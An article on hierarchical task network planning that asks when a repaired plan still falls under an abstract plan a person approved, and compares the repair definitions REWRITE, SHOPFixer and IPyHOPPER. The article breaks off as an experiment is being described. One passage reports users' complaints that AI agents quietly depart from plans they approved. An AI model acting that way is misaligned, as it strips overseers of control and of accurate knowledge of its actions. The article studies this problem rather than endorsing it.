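# When a repaired plan still refines the abstract plan a person approved

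## Abstract plans, methods and repair

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions before carrying them out. A planner takes a description of the world, a set of possible actions and a statement of what someone wants done, and it returns a plan. In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, that statement is itself a rough plan made up of a few broad steps. The planner breaks these into smaller steps until a machine can execute every one.

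A person can read and approve an abstract plan without reading the detailed one. *An Introduction to Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Planning* (Bercher and Höller, 2018) lists communication at different levels of abstraction among the reasons for using a hierarchy. If something fails partway through and the system changes the detailed steps, somebody has to decide whether the new steps still fall under the plan the person approved. Planning theory has several definitions of "fall under", and they give different answers.

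The example used throughout is a person who runs a web service and approves a plan with three steps: BackUp, Upgrade and Announce. BackUp must come before Upgrade, but Announce may happen at any time.

### States, actions and methods

*On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion* (Geier and Bercher, 2011) introduced a simplified formalism. The definitions below follow the version that *HTN Plan Repair via Model Transformation* (Höller, Bercher and colleagues, 2020) uses for repair.

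A state is the set of facts that are true at some moment; any fact outside the set is false. An action is a step that a machine can execute directly. It has a precondition, which is the set of facts that must be true before it runs, and two sets of effects, the facts it makes true (add) and the facts it makes false (del). An action a is applicable in a state s if prec(a) ⊆ s, and running it produces the state (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a). For the web service, eleven actions are enough:

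| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy | disk-free | copied | |
| check | copied | backed-up | |
| export | | exported | |
| encrypt | exported | encrypted | |
| upload | encrypted | backed-up | |
| stop | running | stopped | running |
| install | stopped | upgraded | |
| start | stopped | running | stopped |
| install-on-standby | standby-free | standby-ready | standby-free |
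| switch | standby-ready | upgraded | |
| email | | announced | |

In the initial state, {running, disk-free, standby-free}, the service is running, the disk has room and a standby server is idle.

BackUp, Upgrade and Announce do not appear in the table because they are abstract tasks, which nothing can execute directly. A method is one permitted way of breaking an abstract task into smaller steps, and the method library is the full set of methods, of which there are five here. BackUp becomes (copy, check) or (export, encrypt, upload). Upgrade becomes (stop, install, start) or (install-on-standby, switch). Announce has a single method, (email). Each method's steps run in the order given.

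The person approved a task network, written (T, ≺, α). T is a set of identifiers, ≺ specifies which identifiers come before which, and α maps each identifier to a task name. Identifiers distinguish multiple occurrences of the same task in one plan, which will be necessary for retries. The approved network has T = {1, 2, 3}, where 1 stands for BackUp, 2 for Upgrade and 3 for Announce, and its only ordering constraint is 1 ≺ 2.

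### Deriving a detailed plan

To decompose an abstract task, the planner replaces it with a fresh copy of a method's steps and keeps the method's internal order. Every new step comes after whatever preceded the old task and before whatever followed it.

Suppose the planner applies (copy, check) to task 1. Identifiers 4 (copy) and 5 (check) replace 1. The method adds 4 ≺ 5, and both tasks inherit BackUp's place before Upgrade, which gives 4 ≺ 2 and 5 ≺ 2. The planner then applies (stop, install, start) to task 2, replacing it with 6, 7 and 8, which all inherit a place after both copy and check. Finally, it replaces Announce with email, which has no ordering to inherit. The result is a chain of five actions, and the email can go before, after or between them.

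A linearisation is a complete order that respects all the constraints. This network has six, one for each possible position of the email. One is copy, check, stop, install, start, email. According to the table, copy makes check applicable, check records the backup, stop takes the service down, install and start bring up the new version, and the email goes out.

Höller and colleagues count a task network as a solution if it contains only actions, can be reached by decomposing the initial task network (here, the approved plan), and has at least one linearisation that is executable and reaches the goal state, if the problem states one. Two methods for BackUp and two for Upgrade give four such networks here, with 24 linearisations between them, all executable from the initial state. That is the whole refinement space of the three-line plan. It is finite only because no method leads back to its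 own task, and it can be infinite when methods are recursive.

No action in the table needs backed-up as a precondition, so the sequence stop, install, start, copy, check, email also runs and ends in the same state as the plan above, even though it takes the backup after the risky part is over. Only the approved ordering, which the second condition preserves, rules this sequence out. *A Survey on Hierarchical Planning* (Bercher, Alford and Höller, 2019) describes the general situation with a phrase from the planning researcher Robert Goldman, that the hierarchy puts steps into a plan "just because I say so". Goldman's example is a medical treatment that doctors know works as a recipe, although the reasons it works would be hard to write down as facts and effects.

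The planner's record of its choices is a decomposition tree. Its inner nodes are abstract tasks, each with the method that the planner chose, and its leaves are the actions:

```
approved plan
├── BackUp      by (copy, check)
│   ├── copy
│   └── check
├── Upgrade     by (stop, install, start)
│   ├── stop
│   ├── install
│   └── start
└── Announce    by (email)
    └── email
```

Höller and colleagues treat the tree as a witness, meaning evidence that the detailed plan comes from the abstract one. The tree also shows where an ordering came from. In the sequence above, start precedes email only because the planner had to put the email somewhere. No method and no part of the approved plan requires that order. The algorithms in *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues, 2026) preserve every ordering that the methods impose and drop the others wherever the actions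 do not interfere.

The formalism given here omits method preconditions, which working planners use heavily. A method precondition restricts when a planner may use a method. For example, (copy, check) might be available only while the disk has room. Oates (2026), in *But It Was True When I Checked*, describes two incompatible readings of these conditions. In the planner SHOP2, the condition must hold immediately before the method's first action. In HDDL, the input language of the international planning competition, it need only hold at some point before that action, even if an unrelated step makes it false in between. In Oates's example, a robot ships an order while a separate maintenance task closes and reopens the loading bay, and the shipping method requires the bay to be open. The five actions have 30 possible orders. HDDL's reading allows all 30, while SHOP2's allows only 19. The same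 approved plan and library can therefore have different refinement spaces, depending on which reading the planner uses.

### Repair and replanning

Suppose copy has run, but the file it wrote is corrupt. Under the model, copied should now be true, but it is false, so check is no longer applicable. Höller and colleagues describe a failure by listing the actions already carried out (the executed prefix) and the facts that turned out true or false contrary to prediction. Many such differences are harmless, as when another team borrows the standby server, which the plan never needed.

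When the failure occurs, BackUp is partially executed, and Upgrade and Announce are unexecuted. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) classifies the nodes of the tree this way because the available repairs depend on each node's execution status.

When execution departs from prediction, a system can respond by replanning or by plan repair. In replanning, it discards the old plan and makes a new one from the current state. In plan repair, it keeps the old plan and modifies the part it has not yet executed. The literature also uses "repair" for the problem as a whole, however the system solves it, and Höller and colleagues warn about the ambiguity. Here a repaired plan means any plan that a system changed after execution departed from prediction.

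Zaidins and colleagues describe a program, IPyHOPPER, that goes to the task whose decomposition produced the failed action and tries to decompose it again from the current state. If every method fails, it moves one level up the tree. For the corrupt backup, it would start with BackUp. Only the root is above BackUp, and if IPyHOPPER reaches the root without success, it concludes that no repair exists.

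Replanning looks simpler, and it is sound in classical planning, which has no hierarchy, because past actions matter only through the state they left behind. In hierarchical planning it can be unsound, because past actions can also determine what the rest of the plan must include. Höller and colleagues describe a driver who must pay a toll for every road segment used inside a city centre, with payment on the way out. The methods add one payment per segment, so the original plan has three toll segments and three payments. After driving the first segment, the driver finds the next road closed, and the system replans from there. The new plan has three more segments and three payments. The driver therefore uses four segments but pays for only three, because the new plan doesn't include a payment for the segment already driven.

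The upgrade has the opposite problem. Suppose the email went out early and the installation then failed. If the system replans from the current state with the same three tasks, it must decompose Announce again, and the customers get a second email.

Researchers have mostly compared repair and replanning by plan stability, which is how much of the old plan survives. *Plan stability* (Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, 2006) made this comparison in classical planning. In one of its test domains, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions and replanning changed 66.0%, according to figures quoted in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026). The same paper cites a more recent travel experiment in which repair-style methods kept 86–92% of an itinerary's content and replanning kept 57–65%. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (2026), which tests both approaches on travel agents,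 notes that IPyHOPPER's reuse of the old tree does not guarantee the fewest edits.

Stability by itself doesn't show whether a repaired plan stays within the approval. If the system changes both methods in the upgrade, the new plan is export, encrypt, upload, install-on-standby, switch, email, which keeps one of the six original actions. If the system only deletes check, the plan keeps five of the six. The deletion is much the smaller change by that count, but only the deletion leaves people unable to tell whether the backup works.

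### The revisions to judge

Suppose the system had settled on copy, check, stop, install, start, email. Seven kinds of revision could follow.

- Method swap: the service will not stop cleanly, so the system upgrades by install-on-standby and switch.
- Retry: the first copy is corrupt, and the system runs copy again before check.
- Reordering: the email goes out first instead of last.
- Changed side effects: the disk is full, so the system backs up by export, encrypt and upload, and customer records now sit on another company's servers.
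- Changed task: the mail server is down, and the system replaces Announce with a new task, PostNotice, which puts a banner on the website.
- Changed goal: the new version will not run on this hardware, so the system sets out to keep the old version going with a security patch.
- Changed method library: the system adds a third way of doing BackUp, a disk snapshot, which was not in the library when the person approved the plan.

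The kinds overlap. The upload is also a method swap, but it has its own entry because a person might accept the substitution in general and still object to where the data went. The table of actions also doesn't record where the data went.

*Change the Plan* (Behnke, Höller and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar list of changes, which draws on experience with a planner for Mars rovers: reorder two steps, replace a step, add one, remove one, or avoid a particular effect. In that setting, a user requests the change. For example, a scientist might want to use the infra-red camera instead of the ordinary one, and the planner must check whether the domain allows it. When a system repairs its own plan, the system initiates the change, and the person may hear about it afterwards or never.

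### What the reviewer has seen

The person who approved the upgrade saw only three task names and one ordering. In the basic formalism, as Bercher, Alford and Höller note, abstract tasks have no preconditions or effects, so "BackUp" is defined only by its methods. The person may well have read more into the word, such as a tested copy in the same building. They have probably not looked through the method library, let alone the 24 sequences, and they approved the upgrade before anyone knew that the disk would fill up.

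Coding agents' plans are longer than three lines, but their reviewers are not obviously better placed. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about reviewing such plans. Six of them skimmed, set themselves a time limit or passed straight through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to inspect the result or could reverse it. Even careful reading can miss a problem. One participant described a plan that depended on a connection blocked by a network rule, which was documented deep in another team's wiki. The sample, drawn from the researchers' own professional networks, is too small to estimate rates, though the habits sound familiar.

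The tool that Felder and colleagues built in response folds the implementer's detail into blocks that the reviewer can open, and it treats any assumption or decision that the reviewer does not reject as accepted. This spares reviewers confirmations that they would click through anyway. It also makes it unusually explicit that approval can cover details the reviewer has not read.

Users complain when agents depart from the plan. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 6,623 reports of failed delegation from Reddit and classified 763 of them (11.5%) as departures from the expected course of execution, such as a plan the user had already agreed to. One user, in the researchers' paraphrase, wrote: "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Another 35 reports describe the opposite failure, in which an agent didn't adapt when circumstances changed.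 Mittal and colleagues found no correlation between the number of Reddit reports of each failure and how often users in a follow-up study had met it. Both complaints are reasonable, and a rule against all changes would prevent departures from the plan but make agents fail to adapt more often.

So some revisions have to go through without a fresh approval, and the original approval does not determine which. Two people could approve the same three-line plan, one assuming that the backup stays in the building and the other not caring where it goes. If the disk fills up and uploading is the only method left, a system without a criterion fixed in advance has to guess whether its user made that assumption.

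## Refinement as derivation from the approved plan

One criterion that a system can fix in advance is derivation. A revised plan stays within the approval if a planner could have reached it from the approved plan by applying methods from the library. Höller and colleagues turn this into a definition. A repaired plan, in their Definition 4, is one that

1. can be executed in s₀, the original initial state,
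2. is a refinement of the initial task network, and
3. has a linearisation that begins with the executed prefix and continues with tasks that are executable despite the unforeseen change, ending in a goal state.

The derivation requirement is not peculiar to repair. *HDDL* (2019), the paper that defines the competition language, imposes it on every solution.

Going back to s₀ makes the past and future actions a single plan with a single decomposition tree, in which every action already carried out needs a place.

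### A method swap before the task starts

Suppose copy and check have run and the service then hangs, so that it is neither running nor stopped. The model predicted that running would be true, but it is false. The old plan continues with stop, which requires running to be true, and then install, which requires stopped to be true, so this way of doing Upgrade no longer works. The system proposes the plan copy, check, install-on-standby, switch, email.

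This plan can run from the original initial state. Its decomposition tree breaks BackUp into (copy, check), Upgrade into (install-on-standby, switch) and Announce into (email), and the backup still precedes the upgrade. The plan begins with the two actions already executed, and the remaining three need only an idle standby server, which the hang did not affect. The swap therefore satisfies the whole definition. Of the 24 sequences in the refinement space, seven begin with copy, check. Four of those then stop the service and can't run. The other three use the standby server and differ only in when the email goes out.

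Höller and colleagues also show how to make an ordinary planner find such repairs. They translate the repair problem into a new planning problem with extra facts that serve as position markers. In the example, a special version of copy needs marker 0 and replaces it with marker 1. A special version of check needs marker 1, replaces it with marker 2, and also makes running false, so the surprise enters the model as an effect of the last executed action. Every ordinary action needs marker 2. The methods may use the special copy and check wherever they could use the originals. Any plan the planner finds must therefore start with the actions already executed and fit them into the tree.

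Taken literally, the condition about s₀ is stricter than this translation. Suppose the standby server was busy at the start, and another team handed it back just as the service hung. The standby upgrade now works, but the same sequence could not have run from s₀ as originally modelled. The translation sensibly accepts the sequence because the returned server enters the model along with the hang.

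The prefix condition compares the names of actions and ignores the tasks they served. Zaidins and colleagues note that a repair may account for the prefix by any valid decomposition, including one the system never used. In the upgrade example, each action belongs to only one method, so no action can be reassigned to a different task. But suppose the approved plan also contained a task Archive, whose only method is (copy). The system runs copy for BackUp, and the file comes out corrupt. A new tree can assign that copy to Archive and do BackUp by uploading. If the problem states no goal about the archive, this repair satisfies the definition even though the archived file is corrupt. A system that recorded which task each action served could reject this repair.

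Upgrade had not started when the service hung, so the swap is an easy case. Competing definitions of repair give different answers when a task is partly done. Their solutions overlap with the ones allowed here, but neither set contains the other.

### Reaching the destination without paying

The driver who replanned and underpaid the toll shows why the past has to be inside the tree. The trip runs from A to H, and the library's method for moving inside the toll area has a nested form. To move from C to H, the car drives one toll segment, moves the rest of the way, and pays one toll. "Moves the rest of the way" is again an abstract task, which brings its own payment if it uses another toll segment. The payments pile up like closing brackets:

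```
drive A–C
move C–H
├── toll segment C–G
├── move G–H
│   ├── toll segment G–F
│   ├── move F–H
│   │   ├── toll segment F–H
│   │   └── pay
│   └── pay
└── pay
```

When the driver finds the road closed at G, the task "move C–H" is unfinished, with one payment still to be made at the end. Replanning discards the old tree, including that payment, and starts from a new task, "move G–H". The new plan, which goes through E and F, is a valid refinement of "move G–H", so checking only that plan against the methods and the current state would not reveal the missing payment.

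The complete history contains four toll segments but only three payments. In a tree, every toll segment comes with a payment, so no tree has this history as its leaves, and the history fails the refinement condition. The plan that Höller and colleagues obtain from their translation follows the same roads but includes four payments.

Both cars arrive at H, so a test of the final state can't tell them apart. The state could record the debt, but with only true-or-false facts, the domain designer would have to fix a maximum number of toll segments in advance, because the driver may use the same segment repeatedly and each use costs a toll. In a model with numeric variables, a variable could store the count instead.

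Höller and colleagues consider two alternatives to making the repair system responsible. The domain designer could write the methods so that planning can safely restart from any intermediate state, but this is laborious and easy to get wrong. Or the system that triggers replanning could add the missing tasks itself, in this case one extra payment. Its programmer would then need to know about tolls, and domain knowledge would be kept in two places. They prefer a repair system that preserves whatever the hierarchy guaranteed. The choice also matters for approval, because a person who approves a plan on the basis of its methods can't see patches in the execution system.

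### Constraint or search advice

A planner can use a method library merely to search faster, so some people would deny that methods guarantee anything. On their view, methods are only advice, and a plan that departs from them is acceptable if it works.

Behnke and colleagues argue against this view for cases where a user asks for a change to a finished plan.

1. A changed plan must at least be executable. Both views agree on this.
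2. An HTN problem ordinarily states tasks to perform and no goal state to reach.
3. If a changed plan need not come from those tasks through methods, executability is therefore the only condition left.
4. Any executable sequence would then count as a solution, which is not acceptable.
5. So a changed plan must stay in the refinement space.

The upgrade example illustrates the fourth step. The email action alone is executable from the initial state, so a system that treated the methods as advice could drop the backup and the upgrade, announce a new version that doesn't exist, and still have a valid revision. The empty plan would also be a valid revision.

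The second premise is the weak point. Someone who holds the advice view can add a goal state, say {backed-up, upgraded, announced, running}, which rules out the plan consisting of one email. The plan that takes its backup after the upgrade still passes, but making backed-up a precondition of install and of switch rules that out too. With enough such additions, a library this small becomes unnecessary, because its refinement space is finite and a designer can encode all of it in facts.

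Behnke and colleagues' second argument concerns the general case. Whether an HTN problem has a solution is undecidable, while the same question for classical planning is decidable, so no translation can turn every HTN problem into an equivalent classical one. Some restrictions on plans exist only in the methods, and a system that ignores the methods loses them. But this doesn't show that any particular method carries such a restriction, and Behnke and colleagues mention that translations exist for several restricted classes common in applications. Höller and colleagues similarly write that a hierarchy can model "either physics or advice", and the formalism does not mark which of the two it is modeling.

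Someone has to declare whether the methods in a plan library restrict which plans are acceptable. Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava (1998), in *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains*, treat methods as the user's prescriptions about what a good plan looks like. In their example of a trip to San Francisco, the library has one method for going by bus, which includes buying a ticket, and another for going by train. Hitch-hiking or riding the bus without a ticket would also get the traveller there, but neither is acceptable because neither fits the methods.

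They then let the designer relax this for one fact at a time. The designer can declare a fact "hierarchicalized", meaning that the methods cover every desirable way of making it true. If "being in San Francisco" lacks that declaration, the planner may also use single actions that achieve it and don't occur inside any method for it, such as hitch-hiking. It still can't ride without a ticket, because getting off the bus in San Francisco is part of the bus method, and the planner has to use the whole method. This seems to suit approvals better than treating a whole library of methods as either constraint or advice, because a designer may have good reasons for the order of steps in a backup but none for the way a plan sends email.

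Kambhampati and colleagues also point out a drawback of strictness. Even a planner guaranteed to find every plan the methods allow can miss plans a person would want, because the methods may not allow them. They describe checking for these gaps, which means going through the library with people who know the domain, as tedious and, with one exception, hardly acknowledged in work on applications. So when a derivation test rejects a repair, the repair may be bad, or nobody may have thought to write a method that allows it.

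### The approved level of the tree

Whether a repair passes also depends on where in the tree the approval sits. Suppose the person had approved "copy, then check" instead of BackUp, and left the other two tasks abstract. The initial task network now contains copy, check, Upgrade and Announce, and the refinement space shrinks with every further detail:

| The person approved | Task networks left | Action sequences left |
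|---|---|---|
| BackUp, Upgrade, Announce | 4 | 24 |
| copy, check, Upgrade, Announce | 2 | 11 |
| copy, check, stop, install, start, Announce | 1 | 6 |
| six actions in one fixed order | 1 | 1 |

If the disk is full before anything has run, the person who approved BackUp has already allowed the upload. If the person approved copy and check instead, all 11 remaining sequences contain copy, so none can run and the system has to go back and ask. The methods, the failure and the proposed repair are the same in both cases.

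More detail gives the person more control but causes more interruptions. The level of detail can also vary between branches. Someone who worries about customer data but doesn't care how the upgrade happens can approve the actions of the backup and leave Upgrade abstract. Any set of nodes can serve as an approved plan if each leaf of the tree either belongs to the set or lies below exactly one of its members.

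Definition 4 refers to the planning problem's initial task network, which may not be the plan the person approved. Suppose an operator enters one task, ReleaseVersion, and the planner first breaks it into BackUp, Upgrade and Announce. The person approves those three steps. The library also has a shorter method for ReleaseVersion, (Upgrade, Announce), which the designer meant for trivial updates. If the disk fills up, a repair that uses the shorter method and skips the backup still refines ReleaseVersion, but it doesn't refine the approved plan. A program such as IPyHOPPER, which moves up the tree when lower methods fail, could produce this repair. To prevent it, the system has to make the approved network the problem's initial task network, so that no repair can revisit the decision that produced it.

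### Plan sketches

A person may also approve something less than a complete task network. They might say only that there has to be a backup and that the upgrade should go through the standby server. *Abductive Completion of Plan Sketches* (Myers, 1997) presents a prototype for such outlines, which can mix broad and detailed tasks. The prototype infers the user's probable goals, then fills in a plan that complies with the outline. Myers applied it to crisis planning.

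Behnke and colleagues define a sketch S as a set of task names, abstract or executable. A plan complies with S if, in some derivation of the plan from the initial task, every name in S occurs in at least one task network. The final plan contains only actions, so only the derivation shows that the abstract names occurred.

If the initial task is ReleaseVersion and the sketch is {BackUp, install-on-standby}, every plan derived through the shorter method fails because that method never introduces BackUp. Both ways of doing BackUp pass if the upgrade uses the standby server. Behnke and colleagues show how an ordinary planner can enforce this. They give each method for BackUp a dummy action whose only effect is to record that BackUp occurred, and they give install-on-standby an extra effect that records its own occurrence. A final dummy action has all these records as preconditions, so no plan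 can finish without them. This construction also works for libraries with recursion, which Myers's algorithm could not handle.

A sketch is a set, so it doesn't specify the order of tasks. If the library had a method that put BackUp last, that method would satisfy the sketch {BackUp, Upgrade, Announce}. So would a method with a fourth task, DeleteOldVersions, that the person had never heard of. A sketch specifies only what a plan must include, so the person needs another way to exclude things. The simplest one that Behnke and colleagues discuss is to delete the unwanted actions from the domain. Somebody who wants a backup but doesn't want data to leave the building can combine the sketch {BackUp} with a domain that lacks upload.

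### Letting extra actions in

Task insertion, which Geier and Bercher studied in the paper that introduced the simplified formalism, is a looser criterion. The planner must still decompose every task in the initial network by methods and respect the orderings, but it may also add actions that do not come from any method, anywhere in the plan. Alford, Bercher and Aha (2015) explain in *Tight Bounds for HTN Planning with Task Insertion (Extended Abstract)* that complete and effective sets of methods are hard to write. With insertion, a designer can leave gaps and let the planner fill them. Insertion also makes it decidable whether a plan exists.

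*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with Task Insertion and State Constraints* (Xiao, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The task is to get to the centre of Melbourne, and its only method is a single action, flying to Melbourne, which leaves the traveller at the airport. No plan derived from the method library reaches the centre, but with task insertion the planner adds a taxi ride.

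Few people would object to the taxi. In the upgrade example, insertion would let in the following plans, among others:

- copy, copy, check, stop, install, start, email, which is the retry from the list of revisions
- copy, check, export, encrypt, upload, stop, install, start, email, which makes the local backup and also puts the customer records on another company's servers
- copy, check, stop, install, start, email, stop, which completes the upgrade and then shuts the service down
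- stop, install, start, copy, check, stop, install, start, email, which installs the new version before the backup and again afterwards

All four plans are executable, and each contains a proper BackUp followed by a proper Upgrade, as well as a proper Announce. A goal state that includes running would rule out the plan with the shutdown. The plan with the double installation is the worrying one. The person approved a single ordering, backup before upgrade, and this plan satisfies it but defeats its purpose, because the ordering applies only to the Upgrade in the tree and the premature installation is outside the tree.

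Insertion still rules out revisions that omit approved steps, but it does little to limit what else a plan does. For example, a plan that drops check contains no complete BackUp, and one that replaces Announce with a website banner lacks the email.

Xiao and colleagues describe a similar failure in a footnote. A cleaning robot must always keep 10% of its battery in reserve, but cleaning the floor takes the full battery, so no acceptable plan exists. If someone writes the rule as a checking step between cleaning the floor and cleaning the table, the planner can insert a recharge just before the check. The battery then passes, although the robot has already run it down. Their remedy is to attach to the tasks themselves conditions that must hold immediately before a task, immediately after it, or in every state between two tasks. In the upgrade example, requiring upgraded to be false immediately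 before BackUp would exclude the double installation, but only if someone had thought to add that condition beforehand.

Insertion also has limits when some actions have already been carried out. If a system replans from the current state and classifies all past actions as inserted, the planner must decompose every approved task again, as Höller and colleagues observe. An email that went out early counts as an extra, so Announce still requires another one. If an action can run only once, the planner may find no plan.

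Software for this criterion has been slow to arrive. According to *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026), earlier work reported that no planner implemented task insertion, and more recent implementations work only under restrictions. *Refining HTN Methods via Task Insertion with Preferences* (2019) describes a procedure that assigns each inserted action to an abstract task in the tree and stores the result as a new method. A plan with the same extra action then passes the strict derivation test too, but a person who approved the task before the new method existed did not approve that addition.

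### Close plans and derived plans

Derivation is a different property from similarity, though the word "repair" suggests both. The plan-stability distance of Fox and colleagues has a simple definition, which Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, restate: count the actions that appear in the new plan and not in the old one, and add the actions that appear in the old plan and not in the new one. Measured from copy, check, stop, install, start, email, some revisions come out like this:

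| Revised plan | Distance | Derivable from the approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| email, copy, check, stop, install, start | 0 | yes |
| stop, install, start, copy, check, email | 0 | no |
| copy, stop, install, start, email | 1 | no |
| copy, export, stop, install, start, email | 2 | no |
| copy, check, install-on-standby, switch, email | 5 | yes |
| export, encrypt, upload, install-on-standby, switch, email | 10 | yes |

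In the fourth plan, the system has replaced one action, check, with export. The plan runs, but it leaves the backup untested and creates an unencrypted export. The last plan is as far from the original as any plan in the refinement space can be. No distance threshold would separate the acceptable revisions from the others. Behnke and colleagues point out that when a user asks to replace a single action, a classical planning system only has to check that the new plan runs, while an HTN planning system must also check that the methods can still generate it.

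Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, object to this distance for other reasons. It ignores order, which is why two such different plans both score 0. It also treats replacing one truck with another as no smaller a change than replacing the truck with a boat. They prefer normalised compression distance, which measures how much shorter two texts become when compressed together. That would detect the moved backup, but it still measures resemblance, and a derivable plan can resemble the old one very little. Babli and colleagues find that plans at equal distance from the original can disrupt other agents to different degrees. They instead measure how much the new plan reuses the objects in the old one, because other agents may have booked them.

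Stability is still useful. Goldman and colleagues observe that radical changes in response to trivial upsets confuse users, and a reviewer who can't recognise the plan will find it harder to notice when something goes wrong. The two properties can be combined by using derivation to decide which repairs are admissible and similarity to choose among them. Behnke and colleagues formulate one such combination for reordering requests, in which the planner may make at most k changes and the result must still be a solution. In the upgrade example, if the disk is full before anything has run, 13 of the 24 sequences remain. Derivation admits all 13, and stability favours the seven that keep the original way of upgrading over the six that switch to the standby server for no reason. All 13 also send customer records to another company, which neither test measures.

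## Retries and steps already carried out

When the service hung before Upgrade had started, the system could switch to the standby server without leaving another method half finished. A method that fails partway through is harder to judge. In the general pattern Zaidins and colleagues give, the library offers two methods for a task, one with actions a, b, c and the other with a′, b′, c′. The system carries out a and b, finds that c can't run, and starts the task again with the other method. The full history is a, b, a′, b′, c′. The library permits both methods, but no derivation yields those five actions from one occurrence of the task.

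BackUp fails in this way when copy writes a corrupt file and the check on it fails. In the model, a failed check can't run because its precondition, copied, is false. The executed prefix is therefore copy alone. The system then uses the other method, and the whole history becomes copy, export, encrypt, upload, stop, install, start, email.

A backup exists before the upgrade begins, and the announcement goes out at the end, as the person approved. But each method for BackUp contains either copy or export, never both, and the approved plan contains BackUp only once. Nine of the 24 sequences in the refinement space begin with copy, and all nine need check. Höller and colleagues require a single tree for past and future actions, so one corrupt file makes this plan unrepairable under their definition. Running copy again doesn't help, because no derivation contains copy twice.

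Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues give an everyday example in *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning*. A traveller going to another city takes the bus to the train station, finds the station closed, takes another bus to the airport and flies. Rail and air are alternative methods for the same task, so no derivation contains both bus rides. Yet hardly anyone would say that the traveller had given up the plan to go to that city.

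### What a repair must preserve

Zaidins and colleagues compare three repair programs and link each to its own definition of the repair problem. Their analysis covers libraries whose steps all have a fixed order, so Announce comes last in what follows.

Höller and colleagues proposed a translation they call REWRITE. The new plan it produces begins with the actions already executed, which can come from any methods that fit, and the rest need not resemble the old plan.

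SHOPFixer, the program that Goldman and colleagues built to keep repairs stable, freezes the executed actions, so it can't undo them but doesn't have to fit them into the new tree. It finds the first task or action that the disturbance has broken, then decomposes a task above it again from the current state. To find the break, it keeps a causal link for every precondition, which records the action that made the precondition true and the step that relies on it.

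IPyHOPPER restarts tasks in the same way but finds later failures by simulating the rest of the plan. Zaidins, Roberts and Nau explain in *Implicit Dependency Detection for HTN Plan Repair* that it simulates the plan because its methods and actions are ordinary Python functions. These don't declare preconditions or effects, so IPyHOPPER cannot build causal links from them.

The programs also differ over the preconditions of methods. Zaidins and colleagues write pre\*(a) for everything that must hold immediately before an action a. This includes the action's own precondition, pre(a), and, if a is the first step of a method, the method's precondition. If that method decomposes the first step of a larger method, pre\*(a) also includes the larger method's precondition, and so on up the tree. REWRITE requires pre\* to hold for every action in the whole tree. SHOPFixer requires it for every action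 still to come. IPyHOPPER requires it inside the subtree it has just rebuilt, but only pre(a) for the rest of the plan.

Suppose the designer allows (stop, install, start) only while copied is true, because a local copy makes a bad installation easy to reverse. After the upload, copied is still false. The three actions can still run, so IPyHOPPER leaves that part of the plan unchanged. SHOPFixer detects that pre\*(stop) no longer holds and decomposes Upgrade again, this time using the standby server. The person approved Upgrade by any method the library permits, and the library permits (stop, install, start) only with a local copy, so SHOPFixer's test fits the approval better here.

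As worded, the published definition calls for replanning only the subtasks of a partly executed task that haven't started. For BackUp, that would be check alone, which would rule out a, b, a′, b′, c′. The pseudocode, the worked example and one of the proofs restart the whole task instead, and so does the discussion here.

### How the three sets of repairs overlap

Zaidins and colleagues prove that REWRITE can solve some problems that SHOPFixer can't (Theorem 3) and that SHOPFixer can solve some that REWRITE can't (Theorem 4). Both proofs use the same small example. The original plan carries out task t₁ using method m₁, whose first action is a₁. The system runs a₁ from the initial state s₀ and expects to reach s₁, but it reaches s₃, from which the plan can't continue.

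Suppose the only other method is m₂, which also begins with a₁ but then uses a different action, a₃. All of m₂ can run from s₀ but not from s₃. REWRITE succeeds because it counts the a₁ already carried out as the first step of m₂ and continues with a₃. SHOPFixer fails because it would have to start m₂ from the beginning in s₃.

Now suppose the only other method is m₃, which can run from s₃ but not from s₀. SHOPFixer starts it in s₃ and succeeds. REWRITE fails because no tree that uses m₃ begins with a₁, which has already been carried out.

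The corrupt backup is a case of the second kind, with the upload as m₃. We get a case of the first kind if we replace the upload method in the library with (copy, mend), where mend fixes the damaged parts of a file. Suppose the corrupt file has also filled the disk, so copy can't run again. REWRITE treats the copy it already has as the first half of the new method and continues with mend. The other two programs would have to start again with copy, so they report that no repair exists. REWRITE therefore isn't simply the strictest of the three, because it can reinterpret the history it holds fixed. The other programs can add a fresh attempt but can't reinterpret the old one.

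By Theorem 5, every SHOPFixer solution is also an IPyHOPPER solution. The argument is that IPyHOPPER's conditions are weaker, since pre\*(a) includes pre(a). However, IPyHOPPER's pseudocode stops as soon as the remaining actions can run, so in the example with the local copy it would stop before reaching SHOPFixer's standby upgrade. The theorem seems to need a version of IPyHOPPER that may keep repairing after that point. Not every IPyHOPPER solution is a SHOPFixer solution, as the in-place upgrade without a local copy shows.

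Any solution that both REWRITE and IPyHOPPER can produce is also a SHOPFixer solution (Theorem 6). SHOPFixer's only requirement beyond IPyHOPPER's is that the method preconditions hold, and a REWRITE solution satisfies them throughout, including after the failure.

Applied to the upgrade, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Case | REWRITE | SHOPFixer | IPyHOPPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| copy, then the whole upload method | no | yes | yes |
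| copy, then copy and check | no | yes | yes |
| copy, then mend (disk full, no upload method) | yes | no | no |
| upload after a failed copy, then the in-place upgrade, whose method requires a local copy | no | no | yes |

### How often the definitions disagree

Zaidins and colleagues tested whether these differences matter in practice by running all three programs on three planning domains from past competitions. In Satellite, spacecraft point instruments at targets and take images. In Rovers, vehicles on Mars gather samples and pictures and send data to a lander. In Openstacks, a factory schedules products to fill customers' orders. The disturbances included instruments losing their calibration, rovers losing samples and shipments failing.

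Satellite and Rovers had 20 problems each and Openstacks had 30. The experimenters ran 50 batches per domain, each with one random disturbance at a random point in every plan, and gave all three programs the same plans and disturbances. They stopped any run after 300 seconds. A failed run could mean that the program had shown that no repair existed under its definition, or only that it had run out of time:

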